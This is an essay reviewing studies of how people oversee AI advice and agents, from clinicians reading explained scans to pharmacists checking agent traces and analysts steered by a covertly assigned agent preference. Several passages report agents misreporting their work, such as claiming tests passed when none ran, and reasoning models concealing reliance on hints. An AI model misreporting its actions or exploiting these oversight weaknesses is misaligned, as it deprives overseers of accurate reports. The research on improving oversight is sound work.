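Crowd workers solving mazes are a long way from doctors reading scans. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They counted the direction of the results separately for each outcome:

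| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations usually raised trust, but the few studies that tested whether they protected people against wrong advice were evenly split. In one of the studies that found no protection, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it had misclassified.

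Some of the 23 positive results for decisions come from comparing an AI that gives explanations with no AI at all, which doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the AI's advice. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and explanations. The 0.8-point gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasing amounts of explanation. More explanation made the AI harder to understand, left trust unchanged and lowered accuracy.

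The studies also tended to be small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight tested an AI with heatmaps in a working emergency department. The AI was accurate, but the 45 physicians who used it didn't change their diagnoses.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers and found less favourable results. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Results for trust-related attitudes were also mixed. Some of the falls in trust were welcome because they occurred when the AI explained wrong advice.

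Three studies in that review found that explanations made wrong advice more harmful. Two of them were also among the five where explanations improved performance overall. These results can both be true. For example, if explanations raise accuracy by 3 points when the AI is right and lower it by 10 points when the AI is wrong, they improve the average whenever the AI is right more than about 77% of the time.

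*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which considered explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, explanations or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that the format mattered and that some formats increased cognitive load or led people to rely on the AI too much. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 used self-reports such as questionnaires and only six measured whether trust matched the AI's correctness, so there is much more evidence on whether clinicians trust explained AI than on whether that trust is justified.

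*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies, including those closest to the hospital example. One research team first worked with 24 physicians and pharmacists on cancer prescriptions, then studied 41 practitioners making chemotherapy decisions. The practitioners were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when they came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify wrong recommendations.

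The same team found that physicians and pharmacists often skipped explanations because they weren't interested, because the explanation slowed them down, or because it seemed repetitive, complicated or irrelevant. Others read explanations mainly to confirm what they already thought. The cost-benefit account predicts such skipping when reading takes effort and seems unlikely to change the decision.

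Whether explanations help may depend on the user's expertise. In another experiment in that review, 223 physicians read X-rays with and without marks showing what the advice was based on. The marks made emergency and internal medicine physicians more accurate (p = .042) but had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy (p = .12). These p-values are too close to show that the groups differ. Jackson and colleagues, however, describe a study in which explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, perhaps because only the experts could check the explanations.

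### Asking doctors whether to trust the AI

If clinicians accept bad advice because they don't stop to question it, asking them to question it might help. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested this in a quasi-experiment with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 case histories based on real patients, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on the AI's list in half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the list included the correct diagnosis.

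The physicians who had to answer this question were right 41.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the others (P = .27). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse to 4 points better, so the study doesn't show that the question did harm. But the 15-point improvement that Sakamoto and colleagues had hoped for is very unlikely.

The answers to the question show why it didn't help:

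| | Physician thought the diagnosis was on the list | Physician thought it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| It was on the list | 87 | 13 |
| It was missing | 64 | 36 |

The physicians noticed a missing diagnosis in only 36 of 100 judgements. This corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8, so they could tell good lists from bad ones to some extent but leaned heavily towards trusting the list.

When physicians judged the list correctly, they got the diagnosis right 54.5% of the time, versus 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this link held after they adjusted for the physicians' experience and for how common and typical the disease was. The link doesn't show that better trust calibration leads to better diagnoses, because a physician who recognises appendicitis can both name it and see whether it is on the list.

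The question prompted the physicians to be careful, but the AI gave no explanations, so they had nothing new to check.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Experts can also fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays. They saw the X-ray alone or together with an AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored their assessments against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

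The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its probabilities didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Their accuracy rose when the AI's predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their readings.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent of their own even though both were based on the same X-ray. Underweighting the AI would only have reduced its benefit, but treating the two opinions as independent can make a reading worse than one made without the AI.

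Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The AI also reports a raised probability, but its report is based on the same shadow, so the right answer is still 25%. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by three again and arrives at 50%.

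In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, about this experiment and another with fact-checkers. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, sometimes overruling it when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring attributed this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information, and suggested training AI tools to focus on information that people aren't already using.

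The radiologists saw probabilities rather than explanations, but explanations could also lead people to double-count evidence. If a pharmacist has already seen the old kidney test, an explanation that cites it adds no evidence but may well feel like confirmation. An explanation that mentions the later test gives the pharmacist new information.

The radiologists and fact-checkers relied on the AI too little, while the physicians in Japan trusted it too much. An explanation that only made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have helped the first two groups and hurt the third.

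### Reasons for one side and for both

Some recommendations are hard to check. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes an experiment in which 72 experts and 156 less specialised screeners evaluated 48 proposals for a global health competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a verdict from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the verdict with a written rationale.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that evaluators with AI help outperformed those working alone, whether they saw only the AI's verdict or also its rationale. Adding the rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions. Persuasive and consistent rationales had the most influence. There were also signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals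 with high potential.

The "oversight paradox" in the title is a real risk for a hospital. Staff who read a good rationale may feel they have assessed the case when they have assessed only the rationale. The experiment is weaker evidence about catching errors, because a proposal's potential is partly a matter of opinion.

Showing reasons for both sides might counter this effect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Confirmation bias*, a paper on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones. In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave their own answer, questioned a language model and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on three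 of the four questions. Before questioning it, half read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Across all questions, they scored 73% and the others 69%, but how much the two groups improved after talking to the model didn't differ significantly. The stated confidence of those who had read both arguments was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

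Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which the participant reached the right answer although the model's answer was wrong. In 20, the model changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, combined information from several questions, or both. People can recognize a contradiction without knowing any contract law, but participants had to find the contradictions themselves, spending about seven minutes on each question. The model, an early version of ChatGPT, also contradicted itself in ways that newer models may not.

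In the second study, participants read long answers from a stronger model and could search the web to check them. Half also got research advice from the model. Participants in both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Access to evidence isn't enough to catch errors if people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer.

Consistent with these results, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024, summarised by Recchia and colleagues) found in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse than the better of the two on decisions but better on creating content. It beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better. The overall loss did not appear when only studies from 2022 and 2023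 were included.

Someone who knows more than the AI can spot its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues found signs of this when they reanalysed a 2022 oversight experiment that had more encouraging results. Its participants may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and leaving the rest to the AI. That strategy works less well as AI systems overtake their overseers, because there are fewer questions that only the person can answer.

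### Confidence labels

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, a confidence score worked as well as an explanation, and it is much quicker to read. It can help only if it tends to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, studied what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In the experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labeled as high, medium or low confidence. In eight puzzles the label was well calibrated, meaning high for right advice or low for wrong advice. In seven it was high for wrong advice or low for right advice, and in the other five it was medium.

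People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice on puzzles with well-calibrated labels, and by 2 points on puzzles with badly calibrated labels. People accepted wrong advice more readily when the label was high, and they often rejected correct advice when the label was low.

Everyone saw both kinds of label mixed together, and nothing on the screen showed which was which, so the experiment did not compare two AI systems. Anyone who followed the labels would have done well on the first kind of puzzle and badly on the second. The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels, but not that they can tell a reliable label from an unreliable one. Before a hospital displays an agent's confidence, it therefore has to check on past cases that the agent is right more often when it is more confident.

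Even a reliable confidence score can make some judgments worse. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was very certain. When an agent is usually right, an overseer most needs to catch its confident mistakes, which a confidence score does not flag.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. The system might delay the explanation or require people to give their own answer before showing the AI's. In the cost-benefit account, explanations and cognitive forcing both change the effort involved in using advice. An explanation can make advice easier to check, while forcing makes it harder to accept without thinking.

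Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tested such measures. People accepted advice less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. They performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice showed the same drop in agreement with the AI. However, one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment. Making people answer first seems to reduce their reliance on AI more consistently than it improves their judgement.

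Whether a forced delay is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the delay makes pharmacists catch 10 percentage points more of the faulty changes but also wrongly reject 5 points more of the sound ones. If 8 of 40 changes are faulty, each pharmacist catches an average of 0.8 more errors and makes 1.6 more needless rejections. If a needless rejection does 1 unit of harm and a missed error does 20, the delay prevents 16 units of harm and causes 1.6. If only one change in a hundred is faulty, the delay prevents 0.8 units over 40 changes and causes about 2.0, not counting the time spent waiting.

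A hospital could limit the delay to drugs that can do serious harm. A missed error is far more harmful with these drugs, and pharmacists may resent the interruption less.

Staff who come to dislike a tool can stop using it or click through its obstacles. Several clinicians in the chemotherapy research said they would be reluctant to use a tool that took so much effort to understand. A study of cognitive forcing should therefore run long enough to see whether people start entering careless first answers just to unlock the AI's.

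Giving people something to think about looks more promising than delay alone. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, both studies with a positive result on wrong advice used explanations designed to do this. One deliberately added friction, and the other set out opposing arguments, as in a court. Two studies are too few to show that this works in general, but the result resembles what Recchia and colleagues found when people read arguments for both answers.

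### When explanations helped

Explanations most clearly helped people reject wrong advice when people could check them, checking took little effort, and wrong advice came with visibly faulty explanations. The highlighted path in a hard maze met all three conditions. The written directions could also be checked and were visibly faulty when the advice was wrong, but following them took too much effort. The highlighted words in a beer review were quick to read but looked equally reasonable whether the AI was right or wrong.

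The third condition is the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their AI so that every wrong answer crossed a wall of the maze. But a language model can give a coherent reason for a wrong dose, and that reason may be most coherent when the model has overlooked a fact rather than misused one.

For the gabapentin case, compare two explanations:

- "Dose halved because of poor kidney function."
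- "Dose halved because of the kidney test from the day of admission", with a chart beside it of every kidney test from the stay.

A pharmacist could check either one, but the second takes only seconds to check, and it shows the later, normal result next to the claim that result contradicts. As with the raw-evidence group, a fixed rule should select which tests to show, so that a test the agent missed still appears.

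The same approach would work for the blood thinner, because a list of all notes about the drug would show the later instruction to restart it. It would help little with the methotrexate error, which a pharmacist can spot from the dose alone. If the hospital tests both kinds of explanation, it should therefore report catch rates for hidden and visible errors separately.

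## Whether traces help people check an agent's work

The pharmacist needs only a chart of kidney tests to check one dose change. If the agent prepared the whole discharge, it might read dozens of notes and results, reconcile two lists of medicines, change several prescriptions and write to the family doctor. The pharmacist would then have to check a long sequence of actions, many of which would not show in the final prescriptions.

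*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions, in which agents typically took 59 actions. If each action independently had a 1% chance of error, about 45% of 59-action sessions would contain at least one error. Early errors also affect later results. For example, an agent that copies the wrong body weight from the record will get every weight-based dose wrong, even if all its later arithmetic is correct.

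The trace may also be untrue, because the agent writes part of it. And some faults are omissions. If the agent never opened the later kidney test, for example, no step in the trace looks wrong.

### Small errors in a long record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

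In the first study, people had an agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. People could edit the plan, watch the browser and take over. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

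The errors were small but changed the answer. In six aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Only two people noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section. In the failed pizza attempt, the person believed a log entry that the agent had added three items, although the basket in the browser held only two.

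These figures describe the person and the agent together, with no comparison group, so they can't show how much the trace helped. Participants complained that the trace was verbose, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after looking away. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped or gave up on reading agents' reasoning because there was too much of it.

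### When a reasonable process looks like proof

The second study tested three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished results with each display and could always consult the full trace. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short written justification with phrases linked to screenshots. The third display listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside the requirements it had met.

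| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty results judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Sound results judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per result | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for faulty results correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, the gap between the flowchart and the requirements list would have a margin of error of about 28 points. Each display had its own tasks, two with faulty results and one with a sound result, so the requirements list may have had errors that were easier to spot. For some tasks, the researchers counted "insufficient information" as a right answer. The ranking is worth testing again, but I wouldn't choose a display based on it.

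People who accepted wrong answers most often said that the agent's process seemed sensible. One participant wrote of a wrong answer that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Others were reassured because the display showed evidence for each point.

Judging an agent's process can reveal errors. One participant caught an error because the agent had skipped a required step, checking whether a reviewer had a child. But a reasonable process is evidence of a right answer only if wrong answers tend to come from less reasonable processes, and they may not appear to. For example, a flowchart box labelled "Find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent read the youth price or guessed it. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its plan looks reasonable in 95% of the cases it gets right and 85% of those it gets wrong. Seeing a reasonable plan then raises the chance that the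 answer is right from 80% to only 82%.

The requirements list removed the process, which caused a different problem. People using the list went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. One of them found the context "very torn apart".

### Faster and more confident, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements and assumptions to highlighted passages and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, half of them faulty. They used the ordinary trace for four results and the new display for the other four, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks.

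The effect size here is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
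| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new display than with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 faulty results with either display, but wrongly rejected two sound results with the ordinary trace and none with the new one.

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a result were more confident when it was sound (5.0 on average) than when it was faulty (3.6), so a hospital could use that gap by sending hesitant approvals to a second pharmacist. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped identify faulty results. This comparison rests on only 11 missed errors per display, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero.

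The ticks may partly explain this. The researchers made the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's own account of its work. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display still showed a green tick. Automating the annotations could introduce further mistakes.

Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays. On a busy ward, where staff don't have time to redo the work, the choice of display could raise or lower accuracy more.

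The participants knew about agents but weren't experts in the tasks' subjects, such as museum prices. A pharmacist would know which assumptions about a dose are dangerous, so a list of assumptions might help them more. The agents in the second and third studies ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed. Better agents make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to spot.

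### Other experiments with traces

*HANSEL* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested a display for agents that answer questions by browsing the web. The display reopened the pages behind the agent's answer, in the same state as when the agent used them, and highlighted the relevant passages. The comparison display gave the answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the full list of the agent's steps. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit the right answer themselves.

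With the reopened pages, people reached a right answer in 130 seconds instead of 168. Their accuracy was 82% instead of 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases, compared with 17 of 28 without the pages. Yet their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, much as the Microsoft participants had. Unlike in the Microsoft displays, the evidence was selected automatically by software, which missed about 14% of the relevant pages in a separate test.

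Two other experiments had clearly favourable results. In one, *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about recordings of a coding agent. They answered 95% of questions correctly with an interactive diagram of the steps, compared with 76% with the ordinary log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

But the questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it, whereas an overseer first has to suspect that there is an error. The diagram also marks failed steps in red, which draws attention to a web search that returned an error message but wouldn't flag a step where the agent successfully opened the wrong kidney test.

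Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 people check worked solutions to school maths problems. Participants had to decide whether each solution was right and, if it wasn't, find the faulty step. Each person used one of four formats:

| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% |
| Text shown one step at a time, with coloured values | 80.6% |
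| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% |
| Graph linking each value to the next | 85.6% |

The graph was also the fastest format, at 58 seconds per question against 65 for plain text. A diagram of steps did best here but worst in the second Microsoft study, probably because the errors were in different places. In a maths problem, everything needed to find the error is on the screen, and a graph puts each number beside the calculation that produced it. The Microsoft flowchart summarised steps whose errors were visible only on a web page. The maths result also comes from a pool of 450 faulty and 50 correct solutions, which favoured participants inclined to find fault.

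None of these four experiments had an output-only group, so they can't show whether having a trace is better than having none. The design of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes such a group, and compares an answer alone with an answer plus the model's reasoning or a summary of it.

### Where checking breaks down

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows why more evidence may not be enough. They reconstructed what people did in the 71 tasks where the agent's code contained a silent defect:

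| Stage reached | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest loss came between the first two stages, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

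Displaying evidence can help people who know what to look for, but it helps others less. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. People who rated themselves as more skilled fixed more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

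Participants usually did not realize that their checking had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking pharmacists whether they checked a discharge properly would therefore be a poor way to decide which discharges need a second check.

### When the agent's account is untrue

A trace usually combines actions logged by software, such as opening a file or running a test, with a plan, commentary and final report written by the model. The model's text can be wrong in ways that the log is not.

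Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the three. The final report typically contained four claims and referred, on average, to about 9% of the agent's actions. Any summary leaves most things out, so the low figure isn't a fault in itself. False or unsupported claims are more serious. One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. Another included the claim that the agent had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no upload.

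When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found support in the log for 36. They had picked the claims to cover every verdict of an automated checker, so this doesn't estimate how often agents make unsupported claims. An unsupported claim may still be true. If an agent says that tests passed but never ran them, they might have passed had it run them, but the overseer has no reason to believe the claim.

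When an agent did what it had planned, its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (ρ = 0.55). An overseer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they match even though the agent did something else. The analysis sorted actions into only six broad types, such as reading and writing, so it shows a tendency in how agents describe their work but doesn't prove that any particular report is false.

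Written reasoning has a similar weakness. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The hospital's agent could copy a dose from an old discharge letter and then give a plausible reason based on kidney function. The pharmacist would check the kidney function without knowing to check the letter.

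Even honest reasoning can have a drawback. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) states its finding in its title. For example, a pharmacist who remembers that a patient arrived dehydrated might give that fact less weight after reading a confidently worded argument that doesn't mention it.

In the user study for *ReUseIt* (2025), two participants' responses suggested that trust can collapse when people catch a web agent misreporting its own behaviour. In a hospital, that distrust would protect against the next false report, but it could also make pharmacists reject sound work.

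### What each display lets the overseer check

The gabapentin case shows how much depends on what the screen contains:

| Display | What it might show | What the pharmacist can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | "Read kidney test, then halved dose" | Whether the agent left out or misordered a step | Whether it carried out each step correctly |
| Requirements | "✓ Dose fits kidney function" | Whether the agent addressed everything it had to | Whether it earned the tick |
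| Assumptions | "Treated the admission test as current" | Choices that nobody had specified | Assumptions that the display leaves out |
| Links to evidence | The admission test, highlighted | Whether the source supports the claim | Evidence on the other side |
| Unsearched sources | "Not opened: two later kidney tests" | What the agent overlooked | Errors in what it did read |

In this case, the steps, the tick and the link would all reassure the pharmacist, and all three could be accurate but incomplete. The last row shows the problem most directly. The assumption would also show it, but only if whoever writes the list realises that the age of the test matters.

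Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to know more about what the agent hadn't done. One preferred the requirements list because it showed what the agent had failed to find. Another, using the final display, couldn't tell whether the agent's search was complete: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". Nobody can list every source an agent should have searched on the open web, but a patient's record is finite. Hospital software can therefore list the documents in the record that the agent didn't open, without relying on the agent's account. The list would have to be selective, since a pharmacist will soon ignore a hundred unopened documents. Showing only unopened results of a type that the agent cited would keep it short.

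The log can also help people check claims about outcomes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any such claim that no logged action verifies. If the agent says it checked for drug interactions, the screen could link to that check or show that none was logged. A requirement should get a tick only if software or a person has independently confirmed it, and a question mark otherwise.

Assumptions are harder to list automatically. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding consequential decisions and linking them to evidence, but its benchmark tested language models as monitors rather than people. Pu and colleagues tested a side panel that listed such decisions for users, and it also helped users notice gaps in their own instructions.

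To test these displays, the hospital should plant errors that can be found in different places. The agent could misread a result while following a sound plan, make an unstated assumption, report a check that it never ran, or leave a relevant result unopened. One group of pharmacists should see only the agent's output, and each other group should also see one of the displays. Comparing how often each group catches each kind of error would show whether, for example, a list of unopened results helps pharmacists find omissions but makes them less likely to notice that the agent misread a result it did open.

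## Measuring influence where no answer is correct

Suppose the hospital paused a patient's blood pressure tablets while the patient was dehydrated. When the patient goes home, the pharmacist can restart the tablets or leave the decision to the family doctor, who will do a blood test in a week. Restarting now could cause dizziness and a fall, while waiting leaves the blood pressure untreated for longer. Competent pharmacists will disagree. If the agent recommends restarting and the pharmacist approves, researchers can't score the approval as overreliance, because measures of overreliance need a correct answer.

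Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such choices, the agent does the work and gives advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Testing this assumption requires measuring deferral, which means adopting the AI's preferred option when several are defensible. Researchers can't measure deferral just by counting how often pharmacists agree with the agent, because the pharmacists might have chosen the same option without it.

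### Randomising the agent's preference

The solution is to let a coin decide what the agent prefers:

1. The expert panel picks cases with two defensible options, A and B, and drops any case in which nearly all the panelists choose the same one.
2. For each pharmacist and each case, the researchers randomly assign the option that the agent will favour.
3. The agent makes the best honest case for that option. The pharmacists don't know that its preference is random.
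4. The researchers compare what pharmacists chose under the two assignments.

The estimate is a simple difference:

Effect = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

Suppose 100 pharmacists decide about the blood pressure tablets:

| | Agent favours restarting | Agent favours waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist restarts | 40 | 15 |
| Pharmacist waits | 10 | 35 |
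| Share restarting | 80% | 30% |

The effect is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. Because the coin alone determined which recommendation each pharmacist got, the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, including how many would have restarted the tablets anyway.

In the same table, 75 of the 100 pharmacists agreed with the agent. That figure needs a baseline, and the baseline is 50% however popular either option is. If 90% of pharmacists would restart the tablets whatever the agent recommended, 90% would agree with an agent that favours restarting and 10% with one that favours waiting, which averages 50%. When each preference is equally likely, the two figures are linked:

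Agreement = 50% + effect ÷ 2

An agreement rate of 75% therefore means that the agent's preference decided half of the cases, not three-quarters, assuming nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it. In the other half, the pharmacist would have made the same choice whichever option the agent preferred, and that choice matched the coin flip half the time.

The effect compares an agent that favours A with one that favours B, so it doesn't show what pharmacists would do without an agent. Measuring that requires a group working alone. If 60% of that group restarted the tablets, the agent would have raised the share by 20 points when it favoured restarting and lowered it by 30 when it favoured waiting.

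Researchers also learn little about individuals from this method. Someone who ignores the agent completely still has a 1 in 16 chance of agreeing with it on all four of four decisions. If the evidence leads the agent to drop its assigned preference in some cases, researchers should keep those cases in the analysis under the original assignment, because removing them would undo the randomisation.

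### A trial with data analysts

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported a trial of this kind in October 2026. The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a programme or treatment caused, to analyse data with Claude Code. All three worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme.

The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a voluntary advisory service. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press report on the trial, about 40% of members had enrolled, and the board wanted to subsidise the service for everyone if it raised productivity by roughly 3–4%. The board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to do so, and they had to settle three other questions as well. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage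 points, enough to change whether it met the threshold.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set the agent's "lean", the option it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision and defend it as strongly as the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or conceal unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly contradicted the lean.

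Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes the options, and 新智元 gives the results for each decision:

| Decision | Options | Analysts who went with the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or yield per hectare | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or all equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between enrolled and other farms, or compare how each group changed over time | 82% |
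| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

Overall, the analysts went with the lean 86% of the time. The effect was 72 percentage points (95% interval 60 to 83), which means the coin determined the choice in nearly three-quarters of the decisions.

Some of this influence occurred where the analyst had taken no position. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that on 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

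But analysts who already had a view often gave it up. In the 38 cases where the analyst stated a preference before the agent did, the analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the difference at 53 points (p < .001). One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued for a different choice on two of the main decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

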